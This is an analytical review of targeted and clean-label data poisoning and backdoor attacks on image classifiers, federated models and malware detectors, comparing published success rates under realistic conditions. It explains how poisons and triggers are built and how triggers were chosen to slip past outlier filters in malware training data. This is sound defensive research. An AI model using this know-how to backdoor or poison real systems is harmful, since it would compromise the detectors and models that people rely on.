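To make the poisons, the attacker needs one network trained on clean data, and its weights stay fixed. The program takes 250 steps from each of eight random starting points, then keeps the set of poisons with the lowest B. Each step involves only the poisons, so the attacker doesn't need the rest of the training data. The program also has to apply random crops and flips like the victim's. Poisons made without them worked every time against a victim who didn't crop or flip, but only 32.5% of the time against one who did. Including them raised the second figure to 91.25%. These tests used CIFAR-10, a budget of 1% and a bound of 16,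 and the poisoning lowered validation accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points.

### Why normal training lowers the attacker's loss

Each training step changes the network's weights in the direction that lowers the ordinary loss. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction that lowers the attacker's loss, a short enough step lowers both losses, even though the victim never tries to misclassify the target.

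Geiping and colleagues state this as a proposition, adapted from a classical result in optimisation. It assumes that the attacker's loss can't fall without limit and that its gradient changes smoothly, at a rate no greater than a constant C. The victim trains by gradient descent with step size α_k at step k. If γ_k is the angle between the two gradients, the attacker's loss falls at that step whenever

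α_k C < β · cos γ_k · ‖∇L_adv‖ / ‖∇L_train‖

for some fixed β below 1. Steps must be shorter when the gradients are poorly aligned, or when the training gradient is much longer than the attacker's. (The proposition as printed has the ratio of lengths upside down, but the proof in the appendix has it this way round.)

According to the second half of the proposition, if the cosine also stays above some fixed positive number from a certain step onwards, the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero. Training then reaches a point where small changes to the weights no longer lower the attacker's loss, but the loss may still be high there and the network may still classify the target correctly. The result also requires that the steps not shrink too fast, a condition the proposition omits. If the victim halved the step size after every step, training could stall before reaching such a point.

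The assumption that the gradients stay aligned is the hardest to justify. The attacker aligns them for one set of weights, while the victim's network passes through thousands of others. The proposition also assumes that each step uses the whole training set, but real training uses small batches. If 1% of the training images are poisoned and each batch has 128 images, about 28% of the batches contain no poison.

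Geiping and colleagues therefore measured the alignment while training ResNet-18. On clean data, the average cosine was positive early on and then turned negative, so normal training worked against the attacker. On poisoned data, it stayed positive throughout. This suggests that, in at least one case, the attack worked as the proposition describes.

### ImageNet in less than four GPU-hours

An attacker who poisons ImageNet with gradient matching can download a public ImageNet classifier instead of training one. Geiping and colleagues made the poisons in less than four GPU-hours. They estimated that MetaPoison would need 500 GPU-days, about 3,000 times as much, but nobody ran MetaPoison at that scale to check.

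The experiment used ten random pairs of a target image and a wrong class, such as an image of a burrito and the class "plunger". Each pair had its own poisoned dataset, on which one new network was trained from scratch. With a budget of 0.05% and a perturbation bound of 8, the attack succeeded against eight of the ten ResNet-18 networks (80%), so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 44% and 97%. The attack also worked on other common designs with a budget of 0.1% and a bound of 16.

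These budgets are small shares of ImageNet but very large shares of one class. Huang and colleagues point out that a single class makes up about 0.1% of the data, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size. The poisons all come from the class that the attacker wants the network to assign to the target. A budget of 0.1% therefore means poisoning nearly every Labrador retriever in the training set, and 0.05% means poisoning half of them. An outsider who posts pictures online would struggle to do that. For a luggage scanner with only two classes, "safe" and "unsafe", 0.1% of the training set would be a tiny part of the "safe" class. The ImageNet results don't show whether poisoning so small a part of a class would be enough.

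The attacker does not need every poison to reach the victim. Geiping and colleagues removed a random half of the ImageNet training data, poisons included, and the attack still succeeded in all five runs. With 70% removed, it succeeded in three of five. However, random removal leaves the poisons' share of the data unchanged, so this test provides little evidence about an attacker who can reach only a small part of a class.

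Attacking several targets at once is harder. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1% and a bound of 16, the success rate for each target fell from 90% with one target to 65% with two and 36% with four. Raising the budget helped only partly. With a budget of 4% and 16 targets, the attack succeeded on 18% of the targets.

### Two tests on Google Cloud AutoML

Both research groups also attacked Google Cloud AutoML Vision, a commercial product that let customers upload labelled pictures and returned a trained classifier without revealing the network's design or training settings. Acting as customers, the researchers uploaded poisoned datasets, paid for the training, and then used the trained models to classify the target.

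| | MetaPoison | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, up to 950 images per class |
| Poison budget | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Perturbation bound | 8, plus a slight colour shift | 32 |
| Targets | 10 | 1 |
| Models trained | 20 | 5 |
| Models that gave the target the attacker's label | Over 15% | 1 of 5 |

In the MetaPoison test, the poisons were dog images that Huang and colleagues had made using ResNet20, and the targets were bird images. Validation accuracy hardly changed. A success rate just over 15% means three or four models out of 20, and with only 20 models, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 40%.

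The gradient-matching test is weaker evidence, although its dataset was much larger and more realistic. Geiping and colleagues used only one target, the otter that the model was supposed to label a Labrador retriever. That label was among the model's five most likely answers in all five runs but came first in only one. The models' normal accuracy was 69%. The perturbation bound of 32 is an eighth of the full pixel range and four times the bound in the group's main example, so a reviewer would be more likely to notice the changes. The poisoning budget was again about the size of a whole class.

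Together, the tests show that poisons can work on a system whose network and settings the attacker has never seen. That was an advance on attacks that needed the victim's exact weights. But the researchers supplied the whole training set themselves, so they did not test whether an attacker could get poisoned images into somebody else's data. Nor did they break into Google's systems or affect any other customer's model. In the MetaPoison test, the attacker also knew all the clean images, because CIFAR-10 is public.

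It is also unclear whether the tests involved training from scratch. Google Cloud described AutoML as combining transfer learning with an automated search for a network design. If the service started from pretrained weights, the results would be better evidence about transfer to an unknown pretrained network than about training from random weights.

Nobody can now repeat the tests on the original product. Google Cloud announced the end of the older AutoML Vision in January 2023, shut it down on 31 July 2024, and moved its functions to a newer platform, Vertex AI. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, the AutoML service there became Agent Platform AutoML on 22 April 2026. Google Cloud's *Hello image data*, an undated tutorial, explains how to train an image classifier with AutoML, so this kind of service still exists. The 2020 success rates can't be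 assumed to apply to it, because its networks may be quite different.

### Which targets are easy to poison

A later paper, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching to test how much success depends on the target. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 airplane images, it tried to make networks misclassify the image as each of the other nine classes, with a poisoning budget of 1% and eight newly trained networks per attempt. The average success rate was 78.94%. The attack worked all eight times in 58.67% of the 900 combinations, but less than 40% of the time in 17.44% of them.

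As in its transfer-learning tests, the study ranked targets by how reliably clean networks recognised them. Here the score was the share of correct answers over all 40 epochs of 100 training runs. Attacks on the 50 airplane images with the highest scores succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 94% for the 50 with the lowest. The network's confidence at the end of training did not capture this difference in vulnerability. Two groups of airplanes had final confidence above 99%, but the group that networks had learned less steadily was about twice as easy to poison.

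Part of the gap between easy and hard targets has little to do with poisoning. Clean networks classified one of the study's easy targets, a car, correctly less than 3% of the time, so an attacker hardly needs poison for it to be misclassified. The score also predicts an attack's success poorly for ordinary images. Across 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the pattern did not hold, possibly because 500 training images per class were too few for the networks to learn steadily.

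The difference between hard and easy targets also depends on the poisoning budget. With 1% of the data poisoned, attacks on dogs succeeded almost every time for both hard and easy targets. With 0.1% poisoned, they succeeded on 26% of the hard targets and 66% of the easy ones.

Success also depends on which wrong class the attacker wants. For ships, average success ranged from 67% for the hardest wrong class to 93% for the easiest. To predict this difference, the study takes a clean network, calculates the gradient for the target with the attacker's label, and finds the smallest single step along it that flips the network's answer. The required step averaged 0.119 for the hardest class and 0.085 for the easiest. For horses the prediction was wrong, because the class that was easier to reach required a longer step. A defender can calculate this measure from the network's weights alone, but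 would still have to guess which inputs an attacker might care about.

Gradient matching has succeeded less often in other replications. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the attack succeeded in 35% of the tests. The paper reports that its detection method could detect the attack.

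## Retesting the attacks under realistic conditions

Published success rates for the same attack can differ by 50 percentage points or more, partly because each research group chose its own network, training settings and targets. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues reran the leading attacks in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021) to find out how much of their success depended on those choices. They cite a survey of 28 organisations, which feared data poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. Their results suggest that the attacks of the time only partly justified that fear.

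### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues first rebuilt each attack's original experiment as closely as they could, but picked the targets and classes at random and ran 100 trials. The original tests of feature collision and Convex Polytope used 30 and 50 trials, mostly on fixed pairs of classes.

The retest of feature collision used 50 poisons with a 30% overlay against the small AlexNet-type network from the 2018 experiments. The attack succeeded 92% of the time, compared with about 60% that Shafahi and colleagues had reported for 50 poisons, so the retest didn't start with a weakened attack. With the class pair from the 2018 experiments, airplanes as targets and frogs as base images, feature collision succeeded in 80% of the new trials. That was less often than with random pairs, so the 2018 pair wasn't especially easy.

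They then changed one condition at a time:

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 92% | 88% |
| Victim pretrained with standard methods | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (already the original design) |
| Perturbation bound of 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Victim pretrained on different data | 16% | 100% |
| Victim's design unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
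| Target flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |

Most developers already use the standard methods in the second row. They rescale the pixel values, randomly crop and flip the training images, and train with stochastic gradient descent (the batch-by-batch procedure described earlier) instead of Adam, a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that gradient descent makes networks much harder to poison. Their figures support this for Convex Polytope, which succeeded 37% of the time with Adam and 12% with gradient descent (the appendix gives 12%, the main text 19%). But feature collision succeeded more often with gradient descent, 51% of the time compared with 42% with Adam, so the rescaling, cropping and flipping probably weakened that attack.

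Changing the pretraining data corrects an oddity in the original experiments, where the victim was pretrained on CIFAR-10 and then retrained on poisoned images from the same collection. An outsider would have had to tamper with the data between the two rounds of training. When Schwarzschild and colleagues pretrained the victim on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes, feature collision mostly failed, but Convex Polytope succeeded every time.

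Both attacks were much less successful when the attacker didn't know the victim's design. A third attack, a backdoor with a hidden trigger, succeeded only 2% of the time in the same test. The fourth attack, another backdoor, still succeeded 86% of the time, because its original experiment had already used different designs for the attacker and the victim.

The flipped targets stand in for an object that looks slightly different to the camera than it did in the attacker's photograph. They are a rough substitute, because a mirror image differs from a small change of angle or lighting, and these victims had not trained on flipped images. Bullseye Polytope did better in the turntable test described earlier, where it fooled the victim on about half of the views that the attacker had not used. But that attacker had five photographs of the car, and an attacker with only one would probably get results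 closer to those of the flip test.

### Poisons that a reviewer would notice

Some of the poisoned images from clean-label attacks were visibly altered. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a picture of a cat that feature collision had made unrecognisable, and one of an airplane that Convex Polytope had covered in heavy noise. A careful person would not label the cat picture "cat", so it does not meet the definition of clean-label poisoning, and an ordinary review of the training images could have caught it.

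The original attacks allowed this because their limits were loose. Feature collision penalised changes to the base image but set no maximum, while Convex Polytope could change each pixel by up to 25.5 out of 255. With a bound of 8, feature collision can no longer use its overlay. The attack had already failed without one on a fully retrained network in the 2018 experiments, so the fall in its success rate from 92% to 7% is not very surprising. Convex Polytope still succeeded 80% of the time under the tighter bound, so it had not needed most of the noise. The two pictures are only examples and don't show what share of the poisons a reviewer would reject.

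### Why a percentage is a poor measure of the poison budget

Papers usually give the poison budget as a share of the training set. To test whether this is enough, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share at 1% and changed the size of the training set, with about 50 trials for most of the figures below:

| Training images | Poisons | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 46% | 100% |
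| 5,000 | 50 | 63% | 88% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 76% | 76% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78% | 26% |

Convex Polytope looks like the stronger attack when tested on 500 images, but the weaker one when tested on 50,000. The trend is more reliable than any single figure, because the first row should match the original Convex Polytope set-up, which gave 88% in the earlier test.

Convex Polytope likely declined partly because its victim had fewer weights per training image. A high ratio of weights to images had also helped the dog-and-fish attack. The Convex Polytope victim retrained only the last layer of ResNet-18, which has 5,120 weights for ten classes, far more than the 500 images but far fewer than the 50,000. The feature collision victim retrained all its layers, so it had far more weights to adjust.

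The percentage of the whole training set that is poisoned also indicates little about the percentage of one class, as the ImageNet results showed. To estimate how much of a class an outsider might poison, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted the sources of the first 100 results. The largest source supplied between 5 images (for frogs) and 14 (for dogs), so an attacker who controlled a large source might poison about 10% of a class. In CIFAR-10, that is 1% of the training set, which matches the usual budget. In ImageNet, it is only 0.01%, a fifth of the smallest budget described earlier.

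### A common benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues also designed a benchmark that applies the stricter conditions together. They test every attack on the same 100 randomly chosen combinations of target and base images, with a perturbation bound of 8. In the transfer-learning test on CIFAR-10, the victim's network is pretrained on CIFAR-100, and its developer retrains only the last layer on 2,500 images, including 25 poisons. In the test that trains a network from scratch, 500 of the 50,000 images are poisons. According to the benchmark's web page, new entrants to the leaderboard must publish their poisoned datasets so that others can check the results without remaking the poisons.

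The success rates for the four targeted attacks were:

| Attack | Transfer learning, known network | Transfer learning, unknown network | From scratch, CIFAR-10 | From scratch, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching (*Witches' Brew*) | Not tested | Not tested | 26% | 32% |

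Convex Polytope still worked when the tighter bound and the new pretraining data were tested separately, but it succeeded only a third of the time when the benchmark combined them with standard training. The appendix gives even lower success rates for the known network, 24% for Convex Polytope and 16% for feature collision, so small differences in the table mean little.

Bullseye Polytope is the clearest example of how much the attacker's knowledge matters. It succeeded ten times as often against a known network as against an unknown one. A developer who pretrains a private network instead of using a public one is therefore much safer from this attack, at least in the form tested here.

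The figures for unknown networks would have been higher if the attackers had made their poisons using several network designs at once. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this separately with feature-collision poisons. Against unknown networks, the attack succeeded 19.5% of the time with 50 poisons and 69% with 250. With 250 poisons made using a single design, it succeeded 17% of the time. Each class had only 250 training images, so an attacker using 250 poisons had to alter every image in the base class.

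The last column also complicates the sceptical case. Attacks aimed at an existing feature space are expected to fail when the victim trains from scratch. They did fail on CIFAR-10, but one of them, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded 44% of the time on TinyImageNet. That test had only 25 trials, so the attack's lead over gradient matching may be chance, but the true rate is very unlikely to be near zero. The attacker in this test knew the victim's design and altered 250 images, half a class.

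Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many of the published methods pose no practical threat, but that some of the recent ones should worry practitioners.

### Why gradient matching scores 26% in one paper and 79% in another

*Not All Samples Are Equal* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025; also known as *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*) reports an average success rate of about 79% for gradient matching on CIFAR-10. The same attack scored 26% in the benchmark, with the same 1% budget.

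The choice of victim network explains part of the gap. The benchmark figure averages results from three network designs. Poisons made with ResNet-18 worked 45% of the time on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. Xu and colleagues attacked only ResNet-18 in their main experiments and assumed that the attacker knew the design, the training method and the clean training data. It is therefore fairer to compare their 79% with the benchmark's 45% on ResNet-18.

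Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the perturbation bound and the length of training. The benchmark sets a bound of 8 and trains its victims for 200 epochs. Xu and colleagues trained theirs for 40 epochs and do not state their bound. Results from Geiping and colleagues suggest how much these two settings can matter. Against ResNet-18, with a 1% budget, their attack succeeded 45% of the time under the benchmark's rules. In their own test, which used a bound of 16 and 40 epochs, it succeeded 90% of the time. The two tests also used different targets, and nobody changed the two settings separately, so the size of each effect is unknown.

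The two papers also used different targets. The benchmark draws them at random from all ten classes, while the 79% comes from 100 pictures of airplanes. This difference could have raised or lowered the figure, since some classes are easier to poison than others.

An attacker can also regain some of the success lost against unfamiliar designs by making the poisons with several networks. When Geiping and colleagues used six, two of each design in the benchmark, success against VGG11 rose from 8% to 35%, and the average over the three designs rose from about 30% to 41%. This attacker still had to guess which designs the victim might use.

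### Ranking inputs by how easily they can be poisoned

An average can also hide large differences between targets, even when every setting is the same. Xu and colleagues measured these differences with 72,000 gradient matching attacks. They chose 100 targets from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and trained eight new networks for every combination. Half the targets were the images that clean networks recognised most reliably, and the rest were those they recognised least reliably. The gap between 47% and 94% for airplanes, mentioned earlier, comes from this experiment.

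The score behind this ranking is called ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA. For an input x with the correct label y, it is

EPA = (1/MN) · Σₘ Σₙ 1[fₘ,ₙ(x) = y]

where M is the number of networks trained on clean data, N is the number of epochs, and fₘ,ₙ is network m after epoch n. The bracket counts as 1 if the network is right and 0 if it is wrong. With 100 networks and 40 epochs, each input gets 4,000 checks, and one that passes 3,600 of them has an EPA of 0.9. "Ergodic" is a mathematical term for a process whose average over time matches its average over all possible states. Two pictures of cars show how the score works. One had an EPA of 0.9988, and attacks on it succeeded 22% of the time. The other had an EPA of 0.6775, and attacks on it succeeded 90% of the time.

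Attacks on hard targets needed much more poison to succeed about as often as attacks on easy ones. In a smaller test with ten targets of each kind, attacks on the high-EPA targets succeeded 64% of the time with a poison budget of 1% and 73% with a budget of 5%. Attacks on the low-EPA targets succeeded 70% of the time with a budget of only 0.1%.

The operator of a luggage scanner could use EPA to rank scans of the items that matter most, such as weapons in different kinds of bags. The operator would train a set of networks and record their predictions after every epoch. Xu and colleagues recommend giving the lowest-ranked inputs extra protection, such as manual inspection, a check that several networks agree, or a certificate.

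One limit is that EPA requires the correct label, which nobody has for a new bag. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a substitute, the dominant prediction score, which measures how often the networks give their most common answer, whether or not it is right. On the fifth of CIFAR-10 test images with the highest scores, the most common answer was correct 99.6% of the time, compared with only 80% across all test images.

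A harder problem is that both scores assume the networks were trained on clean data. If the training set is already poisoned, the networks may consistently give the attacker's answer, and the bag will then have a high dominant prediction score that is falsely reassuring. Like comparing accuracies, the method works best for a developer who already has clean data.

EPA also predicts attack success poorly for ordinary targets. Among randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was −0.14, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation in success. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.51, or about 26% of the variation.

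On TinyImageNet, EPA did not correctly predict which targets were easiest to poison. Gradient matching towards one wrong class succeeded on 66% of attempts for high-EPA targets, 84% for the middle group and 25% for low-EPA targets. The low-EPA targets, which a defender would have protected first, were the hardest to poison. This may be because each class had few images, but the sample was also very small. All the success rates in this test are multiples of 1/32, which suggests four targets per group and eight networks per target, so a few unusual images could have reversed the order. Either way, a defender with many classes and few images in each can't yet rely on EPA.

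Xu and colleagues offer two more measures that take the attacker's chosen class into account. One is the size of the weight change needed to flip the answer, described in the previous section. The other, τ, is a lower bound on the poison budget:

τ = max(0, ⟨w, g⟩ / C)

Here w stands for the changed weights at which the network misclassifies the target, g for the average gradient of the clean data at those weights, and C for a constant that depends on the number of classes. Training can settle at w only if the poisons' gradients cancel those of the clean data. The larger g is, the more poison this takes.

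For airplanes, τ averaged 0.24% for the hardest wrong class and 0.19% for the easiest, which is the right order. For dogs the order was reversed, with 0.10% for the hardest class and 0.25% for the easiest. Even where τ is accurate, it is not a certificate, because it applies to one set of weights and the attacker may reach another set that misclassifies the target with less poison.

### Whose worst case is it?

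Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should report success on the hardest targets as the "worst case", because averages over random targets make attacks look too effective. This is the worst case for the attacker, whereas a security test normally measures the worst case for the defender, in which the attacker finds the easiest target.

Which of the two matters depends on whether the attacker can choose the target. Someone who needs one particular face to pass as another person's has a fixed target. If that face is hard to poison, the 79% average overstates the risk, and 47% may be closer. A malware author can produce many versions of a file and needs only one to get through. A smuggler is somewhere in between, and could buy several bags and use whichever is easiest to poison.

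Having even a few combinations of image and wrong class to choose from helps an attacker a great deal. In the airplane experiment, the attack succeeded all eight times for 58.67% of combinations. If an attacker could pick from three random combinations of independent difficulty, the chance that at least one would be in this group is 1 − 0.4133³, or about 93%. The attacker would still have to find it, and EPA would be a weak guide among ordinary images, but the attacker could make poisons for all three and test them on substitute networks.

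Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could help attackers choose easy targets. They consider the added risk small because attackers could always find such targets by trial and error. That seems right for anyone with a few graphics processors, since the researchers' own attack on one CIFAR-10 target took less than two hours.

Even without poison, the clean network misclassified some easy targets as the attacker wanted, in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations. Xu and colleagues removed these cases when they compared wrong classes. If the 94% for easy airplanes still includes such cases, it overstates the poison's effect. An attacker who can choose the target wouldn't mind, but a developer should treat them as ordinary errors that better training might fix.

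### Attackers who know too much

In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) criticise the field for assuming attackers who are unlikely to exist. Some attacks that aim to lower a model's overall accuracy need control of almost the whole training set, so their success is unsurprising. Targeted attacks need much less data but usually assume that the attacker has the exact image that the model will later see. Researchers make the poisons for that image and then test them on it. Cinà and colleagues point out that this raises the success rate and doesn't show whether the attack would still work if the target changed even slightly, for example because of different lighting.

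The objection is strongest for cameras and scanners, where the attacker doesn't control how the system captures the image, and much weaker for files. An attacker who writes a malicious program or an email, or uploads a photograph, can know every byte of the target in advance, and the file may reach the model unchanged.

The survey also defends assumptions that favour the attacker, because they test a system against the worst case. A defence that holds against an attacker who knows everything will hold against a weaker one. But an attack's success rate in such a test is not the probability that a real attack would work. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) also lists impractical assumptions as the first open problem in the field, and calls for tests of realistic threats at industrial scale.

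### A similar gap in federated learning

Researchers have made a similar comparison for federated learning, in which many devices, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server picks some clients, sends them the current model and averages the changes they return. A malicious client can poison the model by returning harmful changes.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that earlier experiments often let a fixed number of malicious clients take part in every round. In practice, the server picks clients at random. They calculate that if the server picks ten of 100 clients per round, an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 to be 99% certain of having at least four malicious clients in a round.

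Another of their calculations overstates the attacker's difficulty. They put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.001%, but this is the chance that the server picks one particular client five times in a row. An attacker with ten of the 100 clients would have at least one picked in about 67% of rounds, and in all five rounds about 13% of the time.

Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks on images, text and tabular data, with between 1% and 10% of the clients malicious. In the idealised setting, every client had similar data and a reliable connection. In the practical setting, data differed between clients, some devices were slow and some connections failed. They averaged each attack's success over the last tenth of the training rounds because the result from the final round alone can be a brief peak.

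Several attacks that succeeded almost everywhere in the idealised version became weak or erratic in the practical one, especially on tabular data. Adding malicious clients did not always make the attacks stronger. But several attacks remained strong on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. The server used no special defence in either version.

This is indirect evidence about clean-label poisoning, because the malicious clients could change labels and send the server altered weights, and the attacker also had to add a trigger when the model was in use. The results still fit the pattern that Schwarzschild and colleagues found, in which realistic conditions weakened most attacks by very different amounts and left some effective.

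In the study, an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed an attack on one tabular dataset, because the share of malicious clients that gave the attack a high success rate also made the model's normal accuracy collapse. The strongest attacks on text reduced accuracy much less and would have been harder to spot.

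## Clean-label backdoors in malware detection and face recognition

Targeted poisoning usually requires the attacker to know in advance the exact input that the model will see. A backdoor does not, but the attacker has to add the trigger to every input on which they want it to work. Some attackers can do this easily. A malware author writes the malicious file anyway, and an employee can put on sunglasses before walking up to a camera. But a backdoor would be useless to the retailer in the spam-filter example, who can't edit the competitor's emails.

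### How a network learns a trigger from correct labels

Early backdoor attacks put the trigger on images of many kinds and gave them all the attacker's label. The images had little else in common, so learning the trigger was the easiest way to fit the labels. But if an attacker puts a small patch on pictures of dogs and keeps the correct label, "dog", the network can classify the pictures by recognizing the dogs. The loss is then already low, so training does little to link the patch to the label.

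Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, got round this by making the image's own content harder to learn. They altered each picture so that it still looked plausible to a person but was hard for a network to classify, and then added the trigger. One method made small adversarial changes to the pixels, and another used an image generator.

Suppose a simple linear classifier gives each picture one score for dog-like content and one for the patch, and each training step changes each feature's weight in proportion to its score. If the content scores 1 and the patch 0.2, the content's weight grows five times as fast as the patch's. If the attacker's changes cut the content score to 0.1, the patch's weight grows twice as fast as the content's.

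The trigger is still visible in the training images, where a reviewer might notice it. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) keeps it out of the training data. The method resembles feature collision, except that the poisons imitate a group of images instead of one target. These images come from the source class, which the attacker wants to disguise, and have the trigger added. For example, a poison might look like an ordinary dog but lie close in feature space to images of fish with a patch. When the attacker later puts the patch on a new picture of a fish, its features resemble those of the poisons, so the network classifies it as a dog.

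Like feature collision, the hidden-trigger attack fails on networks trained from scratch. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version that works on these networks. It uses gradient matching, selects which images to poison, and retrains the attacker's own network while making the poisons. Many clean-label backdoors also required the attacker to know the entire training set. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) needed only representative examples from the class that the attacker wants the model to output.

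### Why malware detection suits a clean-label attack

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) report in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that a company training a malware detector may need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it is so varied. Security companies therefore often get files from threat-intelligence platforms, where anyone, including an attacker, can submit a file. The platform runs a pool of antivirus engines on each file, and their verdicts supply the label.

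An attacker can't control the labels that several independent antivirus engines assign, but can submit harmless programs that contain a trigger. The engines will correctly label these programs harmless. If a company trains its detector on them, the detector may learn that the trigger is a sign of harmless software. The attacker then builds the same trigger into malware. Companies could screen the files they receive, but the volume is huge and the work needs specialists.

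Severi and colleagues ran most of their tests on EMBER, a public dataset describing 1.1 million Windows programs. Its training set has 600,000 labelled files, half of them malicious. Each file is represented by 2,351 features, numbers that software can calculate without running the file, such as its size. The trigger is a particular combination of values for some of these features. The researchers found influential features using SHAP, which estimates how much each feature pushes a model towards one answer or another. The attacker therefore has to know which features the detector uses, but does not necessarily need access to the detector itself.

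### How much malware got through

Severi and colleagues attacked a LightGBM detector, which combines 100 decision trees, and EmberNN, a four-layer neural network. At first they let the attacker change any feature, as long as the new value already occurred in harmless files. They tested only on malware that the clean detector had caught, so the detection rate started at 100%.

With 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set) and an eight-feature trigger, LightGBM detected less than 3% of malware carrying the trigger. With 1,500 poisoned files, it detected about 31%. EmberNN was harder to attack and needed a larger trigger, but with 1% poison and 32 features it detected only about 5%. LightGBM's accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, and false alarms hardly increased, so a normal test before deployment would have shown nothing unusual.

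More poison did not always make the attack on the neural network stronger. In one version with a 16-feature trigger, EmberNN caught 21% of the triggered malware after training on 3,000 poisoned samples, but 54% after training on 12,000. Severi and colleagues observe that the size of the trigger mattered more than the amount of poison, but they do not explain why the attack with more poison was weaker.

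These first tests treated files as lists of numbers. In a real program, many of the features are difficult to change, and some changes would break it. The researchers therefore built a tool that could set 17 features in real Windows files. When they limited the attacker to these features and poisoned 1% of the training data, LightGBM missed 41–44% of the triggered malware in the two strongest versions of the attack. EmberNN missed 59% in one of them. The attack worked about as well when the attacker used a substitute for the victim's model, with 43–45% of the malware getting through.

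The researchers also checked whether the altered files still worked. They applied each detector's trigger to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs and ran the results in an isolated environment. The tool failed on some files, mostly because they were already too large for the trigger. Every harmless program it altered still behaved harmlessly, and two commercial antivirus engines did not change their verdicts on any of them, so the poisons would probably have kept their correct labels. Of the 100 malicious programs, 93 showed malicious behaviour before the changes, but only 44–47 did afterwards. An attacker could discard the files that no longer worked, or write new malware to fit the trigger.

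The attack also worked on other file types. With 1.5% poison, a detector for malicious PDF files caught 21% of those with the trigger. With 2% poison, a detector for malicious Android apps caught about 43% of those with the trigger.

The poison budgets are small percentages of the training set, but they can amount to many files. A 1% budget would be 100,000 poisons for a company that trains on 10 million files and a million for one that trains on 100 million. An attacker could automate the submissions, but so many files from one source might attract attention. The experiments don't show whether a few thousand poisons would be enough at that scale.

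### Effective triggers and hidden ones

Severi and colleagues also tested three filters meant to remove poisons before training. The most successful was an isolation forest, which identifies data points that are easy to separate from the rest. The table shows its results when the attacker had 6,000 poisons and could change only the 17 features. Some triggers used unusual values, while the blended trigger copied a combination already common in harmless files.

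| Trigger | Detector | Triggered malware caught before filtering | Poisons removed | Triggered malware caught after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | LightGBM | 59% | 6,000 | 99% |
| Rare values | EmberNN | 41% | 6,000 | Nearly 100% |
| Blended | LightGBM | 83% | 204 | 84% |
| Blended | EmberNN | 85% | 175 | 80% |

The filter found every poison with rare values and almost none of the blended ones. But the blended trigger let only 15–17% of the malware through, so neither trigger in the table was both highly effective and hard to find. The filter also depended on an informed defender, because it worked only when Severi and colleagues applied it to the 32 most important features. Across all the features, it found about 1% of the poisons. It also discarded 9,000 to 15,000 harmless files that were not poisons, out of roughly 300,000.

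Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, examined this trade-off more closely. They compared eight ways of choosing values for a fixed set of trigger features, using LightGBM and a poison budget of 1%. They tested a sample of the 2018 EMBER data and a newer set from 2024, and repeated each test three times. The results below are for attacks that poisoned harmless files resembling malware, with no filtering. Success is the share of malware that the clean detector caught but the poisoned one let through.

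| Trigger values | Success, 2018 data | Poisons found, 2018 data | Success, 2024 data | Poisons found, 2024 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Blended, 2020 method | 87% | 0% | 72% | 3% |
| Blended, new method | 79% | 1% | 99% | 10% |
| High values (95th percentile) | 94% | 6% | 93% | 29% |

These results are worse for defenders than those of 2020, because several triggers were both effective and hard to detect with an isolation forest. Two other filters generally showed the same pattern. On the 2018 data, the older blended method beat the new one on both measures, although Utomo and colleagues favour the new method and the high values. The difference between the methods may be due to chance, because the new method's success varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

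The choice of files to poison mattered even more on the newer data. When the attacker picked harmless files at random, no method succeeded more than about 17% of the time on the 2024 set. An attacker who submits whatever harmless programs are at hand may therefore achieve little. The study also altered only lists of features and built no working programs, so a real attacker would probably lose some files, as in the 2020 experiments.

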